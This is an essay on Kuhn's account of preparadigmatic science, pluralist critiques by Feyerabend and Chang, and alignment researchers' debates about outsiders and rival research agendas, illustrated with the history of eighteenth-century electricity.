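# Competing schools in a young science: what happens when many outsiders enter, and what it means for AI alignment

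## Kuhn's account of a science without a paradigm

A young science often consists of rival schools, groups of researchers who share assumptions, methods and standards that other groups in the field reject or ignore. Historians and philosophers of science disagree about whether these divisions slow a field down and how a field gets past them. These questions matter in practice when a field grows by recruiting from other disciplines, because a physicist or philosopher who joins may bring a method that everyone can use, or may start another school. AI alignment, research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, is growing in this way. Its researchers often describe their situation in terms taken from the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

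In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) described researchers in a developed science as mainly puzzle solvers. They can concentrate on puzzles because they have a *paradigm*, an achievement that a research community accepts as its model for choosing problems and judging solutions. Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's *Chemistry* each served as one. *Normal science* is research that solves puzzles within an accepted paradigm without questioning its foundations. A field is *preparadigmatic* when it has no paradigm that most of its researchers share. The book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, describes how people work in such a field.

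### Before the first paradigm

Students of light before Newton had no generally accepted view of what light was. One group took it to be particles that bodies give off. Another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third explained it by an interaction between the medium and something that the eye emits. Each school drew on a metaphysical system, usually a version of Epicurus's, Aristotle's or Plato's, and treated the optical effects that its theory explained best as the central ones. Its members patched the theory to cover other effects or left those effects for later. Kuhn counted these men as scientists and granted that all the schools contributed concepts and techniques that Newton later used, but he judged that "the net result of their activity was something less than science."

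He traces that result to the way people gather facts when they have no paradigm. Every fact that might bear on the subject looks equally relevant, so people collect the facts that are easiest to find or that crafts such as medicine and metallurgy already know. A seventeenth-century catalogue of heat would list heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which was long too complicated for any theory to explain. The compilers also left out details that turned out to matter. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it.

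Nobody can interpret such a heap of facts without some prior belief about which of them count. If researchers in a field share no such belief, each brings one from a current metaphysics, another science, or personal and historical accident. So people who study the same range of phenomena describe and explain them differently, and schools form. This applies directly to recruitment, though Kuhn was not writing about it here. Someone who moves into a preparadigmatic field from physics or economics brings the kind of belief that Kuhn thought gave rise to schools.

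A writer in a field without a paradigm can't take any common ground for granted, so he rebuilds the field from its foundations and justifies each concept along the way. He can choose his supporting observations fairly freely, because there is no standard set of phenomena that everyone must explain. He argues with members of other schools as much as he studies nature.

Such a science makes little cumulative progress, meaning progress in which later work, including work by other groups, builds on earlier results. A result persuades people who share the assumptions its author used to choose and interpret the evidence. A rival who rejects those assumptions has no reason to build on it and starts again from first principles. Demanding work such as precise measurement also suffers, because it takes money, time and special equipment, and few people will commit these resources unless they trust the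 theory that gives the measurement its meaning. Kuhn's example is Atwood's machine, an eighteenth-century apparatus for demonstrating Newton's second law of motion. He says measurements with it would have meant nothing without Newton's *Principia*.

In the closing chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn says that before a science has a paradigm, evidence of progress is hard to find except within schools. He remarks that people who say philosophy makes no progress are pointing out that there are still Aristotelians, not that Aristotelianism has stood still. Part of a mature science's advantage is therefore only apparent, since a community with no rivals to question its aims will see its own work as progress. The rest is a real gain in efficiency, because people who need not re-examine first principles can put their whole effort into the subtlest problems. Only this gain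 supports the idea that schools hold a field back, and Kuhn argues for it from historical examples, without comparing how fast divided and united fields progress.

### How a paradigm wins

Kuhn found it surprising that these early divisions ever largely disappear. One of the existing schools usually prevails. Its preconceptions lead it to concentrate on one part of the facts, and this narrow focus can lead to a discovery the other schools cannot ignore. This happened when eighteenth-century electricians who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it.

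To unite a field, an achievement must be striking enough to draw lasting supporters away from the competing schools, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to work on. It need not explain everything, and according to *The Route to Normal Science* no paradigm ever does. A paradigm gains its standing by doing better than its rivals on a few problems that practitioners have come to regard as acute. Even on those problems its success may be partial, and at the start it is largely a promise of later success. The schools must already agree that certain problems are acute, because otherwise a solution would impress only the people who produced it and could not settle the schools' differences.

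Conversion takes time, and no single argument persuades everyone. The first supporters may have little more than an aesthetic preference to go on, but they develop the new approach until they can offer arguments that convince others. Kuhn describes this process for revolutions in mature sciences, where he also observes that the person who proposes a new paradigm is usually young or new to the field. So an entrant can lead to later agreement as well as division. Once most of the next generation has adopted the new paradigm, the older schools fade and the profession ignores the holdouts. Textbooks take over justifying the foundations, and researchers write short articles for colleagues who already know them.

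### The 1969 postscript

In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn withdrew part of this account. A sympathetic reader had found at least twenty-two uses of the word "paradigm" in the book, and Kuhn now distinguished two: the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares, and the concrete solved problems that its members use as models. He also gave up the idea that a field matures when it acquires its first paradigm. He now held that members of every scientific community, including the early schools, share the kinds of things he had called a paradigm, and that the nature of the paradigm changes when the field matures. According to Kuhn, a mature paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a truly clever practitioner will succeed. The label "preparadigmatic" is still used, but after the postscript it is best read as "without a shared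 paradigm strong enough to support normal science".

The postscript also shifted the emphasis from subjects to communities. A paradigm governs a group of practitioners, typically perhaps a hundred people, and the boundaries of these groups change over time. There was no physics community until parts of mathematics and natural philosophy merged in the mid-nineteenth century. Two groups that work under the same name may therefore be rival schools, or they may be studying different things, in which case their failure to agree is not a sign that the field is immature.

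### The case for keeping several systems

*Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism* (Chang, 2024) recounts how the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected to Kuhn's preference for a single paradigm in letters about a draft of Kuhn's book in 1961 and 1962. Feyerabend argued that many tests of a theory require a rival theory. His example was Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a fluid. He said physicists would not have discovered from thermodynamics alone that this motion was a problem for thermodynamics. They discovered it because they worked out the kinetic theory, which made predictions they could test. A field that permits only one paradigm at a time would lose such tests.

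Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, made a related case from the history of chemistry in *Is Water H2O?* (2012). In *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism* (2016), a lecture on that book, he recommends that every field maintain several "systems of practice", meaning coherent sets of research activities with certain aims. He came to this view through phlogiston, the substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off. The theory explained the smelting of metals and treated combustion, rusting and breathing as one process. Chang thinks chemists dropped it too soon when they took up Lavoisier's oxygen. Some writers of the time had linked phlogiston with electricity, and he speculates that if chemists had kept it, they might have found the electron long before J. J. Thomson.

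Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, disputes this history. He argues that phlogiston chemistry was never one system that chemists could have kept. Among its supporters, Richard Kirwan held that the gases now called hydrogen and oxygen combine to make carbon dioxide, while Henry Cavendish held that they make water. Kusch adds that Chang passes over the reasons converts gave for changing sides. Kirwan conceded in 1791, mainly because he knew of no clear experiment that showed carbon dioxide forming as his theory required. The electron story is in any case a guess about events that did not happen, so it should carry little weight.

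Nineteenth-century atomic chemistry is better evidence for Chang, because several systems, five by his count, did exist side by side. Some chemists worked only with the relative weights in which substances combine. Others explained bonding by electrical attraction, inferred the make-up of molecules from the volumes of gases, classified organic compounds by which atoms could replace which, or tried to work out molecular shapes in three dimensions. Each system was good at something the others did badly. By the 1860s the concept of valency, roughly the number of bonds an atom can form, let chemists combine the work on volumes, substitution and shape, and agree on H2O as the formula for water. With that agreement, organic chemists gave up trying to explain how and why bonds form and break, while many electrochemists kept their electrical account of bonding and went on to discover ions. The episode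 is a fair example of the benefits of variety, though chemists also converged a good deal, as Kuhn would have expected.

Chang distinguishes the benefits of tolerating several systems from the benefits of letting them interact. Toleration protects a field if one system fails and lets it serve different aims at once. Interaction also lets researchers borrow results from rivals and learn from competing with them. Chang argues that a field can tolerate several systems without losing the concentration Kuhn prized, because a school with protection and autonomy can pursue its own puzzles without having to engage in disputes. He admits that someone still has to divide the money and posts.

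*Reassessing Kuhn's Theoretical Monism*, a chapter in the collection *Interpreting Kuhn* (2021), argues that Chang and other pluralists overcorrect, because agreement on theory within a specialty helps scientists reach their goals and leaves room for several other kinds of variety. Ross (2025) studies rival approaches in evolutionary biology between about 1920 and 1950, in the work of Sewall Wright, R. A. Fisher and Theodosius Dobzhansky, and finds friction and conflict where Chang's pluralism calls for tolerance. If that is typical, a field would have to promote tolerance deliberately.

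Kuhn and Chang also measure progress differently. Kuhn judged later theories better because they solve more puzzles and predict more accurately, but he declined to say that they come closer to the truth. Chang also counts as losses the questions that a winning school stops asking, so a field could advance by Kuhn's measure while losing ground by Chang's.

### Alignment, and two claims about outsiders

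AI alignment has drawn people from physics, mathematics, neuroscience, philosophy and other fields, and they have brought different research agendas. Each agenda combines a view of what the problem is with a programme of work based on that view. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki entry that discusses the work of the research group Dovetail, reports that the field is "often described as pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacks a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It also says that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm. Some researchers dispute the label, at least for parts of the field such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, where several groups already work along similar lines.

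The worry that outsiders will hold such a field back combines two separate claims. The first is that outsiders, meaning newcomers trained in another discipline, increase the number of schools. The second is that more schools slow progress. Either could be true without the other. Outsiders might found new schools that do no harm, as Chang would expect. Or having more schools might slow progress, but outsiders might mostly join existing ones, or even produce the achievement that unites the schools.

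Whether more schools slow a field also depends on what they do with one another's work. A field is fragmented when its schools do not use, test or build on each other's results. It can have plenty of diversity, meaning a variety of approaches, with little fragmentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* notes that the philosopher John Dewey argued in 1938 for the benefits of combining disciplinary diversity with coordination.

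When nineteenth-century electrochemists passed a current through water, hydrogen appeared at one electrode and oxygen at the other, in some experiments as much as three feet apart. For about a century they could not agree on how a single particle of water could break up in two places. Yet, as Chang points out, their experimental practices became fairly stable and uniform, and the field flourished. Chemists of the same period disagreed about whether atoms existed, but they used the same laws of combining weights, which came out of atomic theory.

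Joseph Priestley and Lavoisier had a harder kind of disagreement, over what a competent experimenter should find when heating the red calx of mercury, now called mercury oxide. According to Kusch, Priestley held that a careful worker would always detect some carbon dioxide, while Lavoisier attributed any carbon dioxide to contamination. Neither could build on the other's result at that point. Even so, Lavoisier took over Priestley's production of oxygen and made it central to his own chemistry.

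## What alignment researchers say about newcomers and rival agendas

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI alignment, described a field in which even that much borrowing is rare. He wrote that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled people does not let it finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he saw each able newcomer with a vision of their own set off in a direction nobody else was taking.

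Soares thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, got no help from each other's research programmes. In his view, John Wentworth, an independent researcher who tries to develop a mathematical theory of abstraction, did not speed up either of them by joining the field. Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment researchers produce knowledge, did not speed up those three, and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's work did not overlap with that of any of the four.

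The claim covers only people capable of leading research. Soares granted that a leader sometimes finds one or two collaborators who see the problem the same way, and he guessed that helpers and operational support could make a leader about twice as fast. He had also tried a few ways to get several leaders to work in the same direction, but none succeeded.

His explanation is that the space of possible approaches is enormous and most people can make no progress in it without an intuition to guide them. People with a usable intuition are rare and scattered, so the next one to turn up will probably take a new direction. Kuhn traced a young field's divisions partly to beliefs that people bring from other sciences. On Soares's account, outsiders would be only a minor cause, because the divisions result mainly from the size of the space and would persist even if alignment recruited only computer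 scientists.

Soares called all this "fine and healthy". He thought fields often grow this way, with individuals going their own way and later generations following whoever found something impressive, as they followed Newton and Einstein. But he was bothered by how long it takes.

### Thirty years on every path

Soares illustrated the worry with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of work on it. The field then needs 30 years from the day the first leader began, however many others join. He added that real approaches take different amounts of time, so newcomers shorten the wait a little on average.

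How much they shorten a 30-year path depends on why it takes that long. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities.

Suppose that finishing times are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 years. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so a path that has already run for 25 years is no more likely to succeed next year than one that began yesterday. The chance that a single path is still unfinished after *t* years is e^(−t/30). The chance that five paths are all unfinished is the fifth power of this, e^(−t/6), so the expected wait for the first success is 6 years. A reader made the same point in reply to Soares: under this assumption, the expected wait with *n* leaders on separate paths is 30/*n* years, so their efforts add up fully, as if they were all working together on one project.

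Now suppose that each path needs a fixed 20 years of groundwork, followed by a stage whose length is exponentially distributed with an average of 10 years. One path still takes 30 years on average. With five paths, the average wait for the first to finish the second stage falls from 10 years to 2, but the groundwork still takes 20, so the first success comes after 22 years on average.

| Number of paths, all begun together | Expected years to first success: every path takes exactly 30 | Exponential, mean 30 | 20 fixed years plus exponential, mean 10 |
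|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 22 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 20.5 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 20.1 |

The memoryless case implies that 25 years of study have brought the answer no closer, which is a strange picture of research. The case with fixed groundwork is more believable, and it mostly supports Soares, but it assumes that every leader does the groundwork alone from the beginning. Another reader doubted this, because people who enter late can read what others have tried, including the failures, and take a more direct path than the pioneers did. Someone who joined in year ten might then start level with the pioneers instead of ten years behind. Soares allowed for something similar when he said that the workable paths may be visible only to people who grew up with the first generation's partial successes and mistakes. If so, a field can have many agendas and still make cumulative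 progress, because newcomers use results from agendas they don't want to join.

### When most paths fail

Several readers rejected the premise that every path would succeed. One argued that most paths fail, and that nobody can tell which ones will until somebody explores them. If so, adding paths raises the chance that at least one works, which matters more than how soon it does. For example, if each path independently has a 10 per cent chance of working, five paths have a 41 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and twenty have an 88 per cent chance.

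That argument depends heavily on the paths being independent. Suppose they all rely on one assumption, which has an even chance of being false, and each has a 20 per cent chance of working if the assumption is true. Any single path still has a 10 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only 34 per cent with five paths and 49 per cent with twenty. Adding more paths can never raise it above 50 per cent. A field in this position gains more from one entrant who doubts the shared assumption than from a dozen who accept it. It is reasonable to look for such doubters in other disciplines, though a group of entrants from the same discipline may bring a shared assumption of their own.

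None of this removes the need for time. One reader simulated samples in which a few results are far better than the rest, and found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the sample size. The reader conceded that Soares's point still holds if each bet needs a minimum number of years to produce results.

Another reader gave a less flattering explanation for why alignment research often fails to build on earlier work. In conventional academia, the reader said, researchers who reinvent an idea in slightly nicer form will struggle to publish it, so they build on existing work even if they don't enjoy it. The online forums where much alignment research appears reward reinvention. The reader thought the field could be several years ahead if people had built on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on agents and prediction. On this view, outsiders from academia might reduce fragmentation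 by bringing the habit of building on earlier work, which the field lacks. But academic reviewers can insist on this only where they agree about which earlier work counts, and Kuhn thought that young fields lack this agreement.

Leaders of rival agendas do at least read one another's work. Soares studied Wentworth's for a time and published a review. He liked Wentworth's intuitions and his ambition to solve the whole problem, but thought the technical ideas were oversold. A researcher who examines a rival's result closely has tested it, even without building on it, so "no synergy" is a less serious criticism than fragmentation.

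### Different starting points, one problem

A year before Soares wrote about stacking, Wentworth described a movement in the other direction on Daniel Filan's alignment research podcast, in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The longer people stay in the field, he said, the more they tend to converge on a similar view. He, Christiano and the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant had come from "extremely different directions" and were by then all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where the concepts that humans use to describe the world come from. He likened this to convergent evolution, and explained it with an idea from the analysis of games such as chess, where a player has to think several moves ahead before the real difficulty appears. Newcomers, in his account, see different problems because they have not yet followed their first ideas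 far enough to reach the common obstacle.

Both men were talking about Wentworth and Christiano, and both could be right, because two people can work on the same problem without using each other's results. Agreement on the problem still matters, since on Kuhn's account no paradigm can win without it.

The remark is weak evidence for convergence. It concerns three people, including Wentworth himself. People who never came to share the common view may have left, or may not have seemed to him to have thought about it for long enough. But if researchers do converge from separate starting points, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among people who took the same course from the same teachers. That would be a reason to recruit from several disciplines, even for someone who wants a single paradigm. One reader of the interview concluded instead that researchers who each find the same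 approach most promising should stick with it and not spread out merely for variety.

### A mostly separate community

Wentworth later lost his optimism. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he wrote that he had long hoped the field would move from preparadigmatic to paradigmatic work, but that this hope was "basically dead". He thought a partial paradigm had formed around the wrong problems, and he compared most researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

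Wentworth offers two mechanisms, one of which is selection. Alice, a hypothetical new researcher, takes up the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows even when its outward behaviour or sensor readings could mislead people. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob, another newcomer, takes up debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He soon has small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people left in it are working on tractable problems, whether or not those are the important ones. Wentworth accepts that the tractable problems could turn out to be the right ones.

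The other mechanism operates in an individual researcher's thinking. Carol, a researcher, starts to see the hardest part of a problem, can't find a place to begin, flinches, and goes back to something easier. She comes up with a justification afterwards, and if someone talks her out of it, she finds another.

Wentworth says physicists tend not to turn away from the hard parts of alignment. Once they understand those parts, they see ways to make progress, as he thought many people did at ILIAD, a theory conference on alignment. He blames the field's main source of recruits, student clubs in the effective altruism movement, for supplying ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who lack the background to do this. He wants people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc. They don't need the credential (Wentworth himself has only an undergraduate degree), but he claims that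 a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, gives less general technical ability than one in physics. He had tried to train people to that level and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

The last step of Wentworth's proposal is for the physicists, if many did enter, to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, with its own venues, so that their peers reward progress on the hard problems. This would deliberately create a new school. Chang's case for tolerating rival systems would support the plan, but, as Kuhn noted, a group without critics may overrate its own progress.

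Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, and refers sceptics to arguments elsewhere. A reader who rejects that premise has little reason to accept the rest. The selection mechanism is better supported than the claims about physicists, because people who disliked the essay's tone confirmed parts of it from experience. One, who had quit alignment, said funders wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas. Another was happier after he or she stopped focusing on publishing papers, but said short grants had delayed the change because grant-holders have to show visible progress.

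Critics objected to the recruitment plan on several grounds. An organiser of ML4Good, a series of training camps in AI safety, said that people had more or less tried it already. The organiser had once recruited for ability, inviting medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris to work on alignment. But the people who did well in the long run were others who cared about the problem, had read the field's literature and were willing to publish their work online. The same critic cited Scott Aaronson, an eminent theoretical computer scientist who spent time at OpenAI and, in the critic's judgement, applied techniques he already knew to a part of the problem that suited them. Kuhn would predict this of an outsider, but it is one case judged by one observer. The students were also much younger than the postdocs Wentworth has in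 mind, as the critic admitted, so Wentworth's plan remains largely untested.

Others disputed the standard itself. One argued that a field without a paradigm demands a physicist's kind of intelligence less than it demands unusual judgement, which includes noticing one's own confusion, inventing concepts, and moving between fine detail and large structure. Another thought that a good share of science and engineering degrees could supply the technical fluency. This researcher also thought that physicists working only with each other would pick interesting problems and perhaps solve alignment by 2178, but attached many caveats to the forecast.

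Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was uneasy at seeing the conference held up as a model. He considers theoretical work important and neglected, but thinks that if it succeeds, it will do so by engaging with mundane experimental research. He also passed on a warning from a colleague, Adam Shai, that people who reject the mainstream approach should show that theirs does better, and should avoid becoming outsiders who say interesting things but make no progress. Someone replying to him defended part of Wentworth's case, arguing that foundational research has far fewer people than experimental work, so an extra researcher adds more there. They added that as the experimental approach comes to dominate, it may become harder to attract talent to foundational work and keep up a coherent discussion.

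Two later reviews were published alongside *The Field of AI Alignment*, one hostile and one favourable. The hostile reviewer said that Wentworth was wrong on checkable facts, such as the technical background of the scholars at MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, and that much of what he calls streetlighting sensibly prioritises problems that people can solve. The favourable reviewer found his account of the field's incentives insightful, but objected to treating alignment as a single problem that everyone must tackle directly, and thought that good research can also come from well-developed curiosity and taste. This objection matters for newcomers because a physicist who joins to solve a given problem needs the field to have identified it correctly, while one who joins to understand how AI systems work does not.

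### Solving problems that rivals recognise

Wentworth also advises individual researchers in a field without a paradigm to expect to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames (their ways of seeing the problem), tools, agenda and strategy. Such discussion spreads ideas, and in his view it is a necessary step towards a paradigm.

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn. Kwa argues that a paradigm is an approach that has proved itself by solving problems, and that it wins because people who don't share its assumptions can see that it has solved something important. In Kwa's view, researchers don't arrive at a paradigm by exchanging frames until everyone holds a weighted average of them. They should talk to other groups mainly to learn which problems those groups consider important, then work on those problems with their own methods. Kwa lists five people whose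 clusters a result should impress: Soares; Christiano; Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Jan Leike, who works on supervising capable AI systems; and David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks. Kwa later added that a researcher must first develop a frame by solving some problems with it.

Kwa is closer to Kuhn's text on the main point. Kuhn treats the constant explaining of foundations as a symptom of having no paradigm, not as a way to get one. The electricians who tried to bottle their supposed fluid fit Kwa's view less well, because they were following their own theory, not trying to solve a problem their rivals had chosen. So a school that follows its own preconceptions may also produce the unifying result, as long as it keeps enough contact with the other schools for them to notice it. Wentworth's separate community could meet that condition, but only if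 its members published results that experimentalists could check or use.

Following Kwa's advice also requires a problem that all five clusters recognise and a solution they would all accept. The solution may be harder to find. An experiment on present-day models could satisfy Leike and Bau but not Soares, if he thought its results were weak evidence about much more capable systems.

### Building agreement deliberately

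A writer then still new to the field argued from this difficulty that alignment researchers should work towards agreement rather than wait for it. In most sciences, rival theories predict different results, and experiments gradually rule out the wrong ones. Classical mechanics gave wrong predictions for the light that hot bodies emit and for the way light knocks electrons out of metal. Quantum mechanics predicted both correctly, and physicists adopted it without anyone organising the change. Alignment agendas differ over how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks. Nobody could run an experiment to decide between them before such a system existed, and by then a failure might be too damaging to learn from.

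Researchers disagree about how much success on weaker systems tells us about AGI. Views range from thinking that a method that works on weaker systems will work on AGI, which makes alignment an ordinary experimental science, to thinking that such success is no evidence about AGI. Most people are somewhere in between. Two researchers can therefore look at the same successful experiment, and one will think the problem is nearly solved while the other thinks nothing has changed. The comparison of paths above also left out this disagreement, since it was based on the years to a first success and on the assumption that everyone would recognise one.

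The writer wants researchers to try to agree on whether a given agenda, *if* it succeeded, would help to align an AGI, even if they disagree about which agenda is best or most likely to succeed. Researchers could state the assumptions behind each agenda, and people outside an agenda could look for flaws in it. This can itself be technical research. For example, Stuart Armstrong argued that an observer who knows only how a person behaves can attribute almost any values to that person, which challenged an assumption behind plans to have AI learn human values by observation. The writer also suggests conferences on foundations and a newsletter to collect arguments now scattered through comment threads. The writer endorses Shimi's case for encouraging varied agendas, and wants the field to have many of them with little fragmentation.

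This has drawbacks, most of which the writer concedes. A few respected people could talk the field out of a good idea, particularly if others defer to them. The most experienced researchers would also have to spend time checking foundations instead of building on them, since a beginner who hasn't worked in any agenda can't easily compare them. One commenter would put nearly all the effort into finding out whether evidence from weaker systems carries over to AGI. If it does, experiments can settle most of the other questions. The commenter also expected the evidence to become more informative as systems approached human ability, because it would be surprising if lessons from an almost-AGI failed abruptly at the next step. That argument is stronger now, because the systems available for experiments are far closer to AGI. Researchers who expect behaviour to change abruptly at high capability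 will still reject it.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Wentworth's essay includes a parable about how a view can be adopted without being shown to be correct. The head of an AI company wants to reach AGI first and needs a safety strategy, and he meets two clever researchers. One has a theory that racing is incompatible with safety, and the other has a theory that, read loosely, permits racing. The company adopts the second theory as its policy.

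Richard Ngo, who worked on alignment at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that something like this happened to the whole field. He writes that alignment began a partial paradigm shift towards a more empirical approach at about the time OpenAI was founded. Christiano supplied much of the reasoning, including the idea that AGI might arrive through existing methods, without any deep new insight into intelligence. By 2018 there were three main proposals for supervising systems too capable for a human to check directly, one each from Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving, whose proposal was debate. But the engineering that all three went on to do was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic scaled up language models and then added this technique.

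That looks like the convergence people had wished for, with separate groups extending a shared method. Ngo objects that the method also made AI systems much more useful and helped the companies race ahead, and that the work differed little from what someone interested only in capability would have done. He thinks researchers accepted it for two bad reasons. The first is that individuals could nearly always argue that their own project would slightly improve the outcome. The second is that the community was too afraid of criticising powerful people, and too committed to charitable interpretation, to challenge such arguments in public. He includes himself in this criticism, since he once voted down a post by Shimi on the subject, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

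Ngo has better evidence for what people built than for why they built it. He admits that it is hard to know what led any particular person to endorse an argument. Christiano has defended the work on human feedback and disputes that it was very important to ChatGPT's success. Ngo also grants that Christiano's forecast has held up, since AI has come much closer to AGI without fundamental discoveries about intelligence. A correct forecast is a good reason to join the school that made it, so bad motives can't be the whole explanation. The history does show that agreement in a field can depend a good deal on who employs its members, and we can't tell how much by counting the researchers who share a method.

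Ngo looks for newcomers who are financially, socially and emotionally independent of the existing field. In Wentworth's diagnosis, the field settled on the wrong problems because its recruits were not able enough to see how to make progress on the right ones, so more able recruits might correct it. But the people in Ngo's account were very able, and their ability made them better at finding justifications. An outsider who keeps a university post elsewhere has some of the independence Ngo wants, but loses much of it on taking a job at an AI company. Ngo also wants researchers who make complicated strategic decisions to name the beliefs those decisions depend on, and to admit it when events prove the beliefs wrong.

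## Four fields that outsiders entered or schools divided

Alignment researchers who argue about newcomers often appeal to the history of science, as Soares did with Newton and Einstein. Older fields are useful evidence because we know how they turned out. Electricity is a good first case because Kuhn used it to show how a science acquires its first paradigm, and historians have since studied the same history.

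### Electricity and the Leyden jar

In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. In *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn groups the theories by the effects they treated as basic. Some experimenters treated attraction and electrification by rubbing as basic. They attributed repulsion to mechanical rebound and postponed the study of conduction, which Stephen Gray had discovered in 1729. A smaller group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Others started from conduction and described electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, but they had trouble explaining many cases of attraction and repulsion.

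These groups divided the field but did not badly fragment it. Most of the experimenters read one another's work, and all their theories drew on the idea that particles in motion explain physical effects. Gray published his results in 1730, and by 1733 Charles Dufay of the Paris Academy of Sciences had taken them up and published his own work, as Wilson (2023) recounts in *The Great Instauration of the Eighteenth Century*.

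Nobody could train as an electrician, so it is hard to say who the outsiders were. Benjamin Franklin was a printer in Philadelphia. Jean-Antoine Nollet, who became the leading electrician in Europe, had a degree in theology. Ewald von Kleist, who made one of the main discoveries of the century, was a judge and the dean of a cathedral chapter. Wilson thinks this mixture of backgrounds was probably fruitful, but gives most of the credit to the new scientific journals, which turned scattered investigators into a community.

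Kleist made his discovery in 1745 while trying to build a portable device that would set fire to alcohol with a spark. He put a nail into a narrow medicine bottle of alcohol and touched the nail to his electrical machine. When he then grasped the nail he got a violent shock, but only if he was holding the bottle. None of the people he wrote to could repeat this, because he had not made clear that they had to hold the bottle while charging it. Early in 1746 Pieter van Musschenbroek gave a more exact description of a similar experiment at Leiden, and the device became known as the Leyden jar.

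Most electricians believed that electrical matter could pass through glass. If so, a hand on the outside of the bottle should have let the charge leak away, and thin glass should have leaked more than thick glass. Experimenters found instead that thinner glass gave a stronger shock. *Kleist, Ewald Georg von*, a biographical entry by the historian John Heilbron, calls this result a "deathblow" to the traditional approach.

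Kuhn credited the Leyden jar to the fluid theorists' attempt to bottle electricity, and thought that someone exploring at random might never have found it. According to Heilbron, both Kleist and Musschenbroek found it by chance. Wilson describes every important discovery in his account of eighteenth-century electricity as accidental, though he allows that some investigators may have presented their work that way for effect. The jar is therefore poor evidence that a school's preconceptions lead it to the discovery that unites a field. It is better evidence for Kuhn's view that schools need to agree on which problems are acute, because it raised a problem that no school had set but every school had to deal with.

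Kuhn also says little about how close the electricians had come to agreement before Franklin. Nollet proposed in 1745 that an electrified body sends out jets of electrical matter, and that nearby objects and the air send back a stream that roughly balances them. The jets spread out as they leave the body, while the returning stream is fairly even. Light objects move away from the body or towards it depending on which flow is stronger where they are. According to Gauvin's *Sparks and Lightning*, this theory had wider support until 1752 than any earlier theory of electricity. Franklin was competing with a dominant theory as well as many small schools, so his victory looks partly like the revolutions Kuhn described in mature sciences.

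Franklin proposed in 1747 that there is a single electrical fluid, which people can move from one body to another but cannot create or destroy. A body with more than its normal share has a positive charge, and one with less has a negative charge. When someone charges a Leyden jar, the inside gains as much fluid as the outside loses. The person holding the jar matters because they give the fluid a path away from the outside. Connecting the inside to the outside restores the balance, and the electricity disappears. Nollet could not explain this disappearance, because his system allowed charges to differ in quantity but not to be opposites that cancel.

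To make this work, Franklin had to assume that the fluid cannot pass through glass. Nollet made the good objection that an electrified object brought near a sealed bottle moves a feather inside it. Nollet could say that electrical matter went through the glass and pushed the feather, but Franklin had to accept that electricity acts at a distance through the glass. Each man could explain something that the other had trouble explaining.

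### Two negative bodies

Franklin's theory also failed to explain the basic fact that two negatively charged bodies repel each other. In the theory, the fluid causes repulsion, and negatively charged bodies have lost some of it. They should therefore repel each other less, and there is no obvious reason for them to repel at all.

Franz Aepinus, a mathematician who had come to electricity through his student Johan Wilcke, dealt with this in 1759. He kept the single fluid and added a force of repulsion between particles of ordinary matter. William Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian of science, set out why the theory needs such a force, and the reasoning is easiest to follow in modern notation. Let *q* be the amount of fluid in a body and *m* the amount of ordinary matter, in units that make *q* equal to *m* when the body is neutral. At a fixed distance, the fluid in one body repels the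 fluid in the other with a strength of q₁q₂. The fluid in each body attracts the matter in the other, with strengths of q₁m₂ and m₁q₂. If matter also repels matter, with a strength of m₁m₂, the total repulsion is

q₁q₂ − q₁m₂ − m₁q₂ + m₁m₂ = (q₁ − m₁)(q₂ − m₂).

For two neutral bodies this is zero, as it should be. For two bodies that have both lost fluid, it is the product of two negative numbers, which is positive, so they repel. Without the last term on the left, any two neutral bodies would attract each other electrically, and two bodies with no fluid left would not affect each other. Aepinus saw no reason why matter should not exert several kinds of force, so it could repel other matter electrically even though gravity makes it attract.

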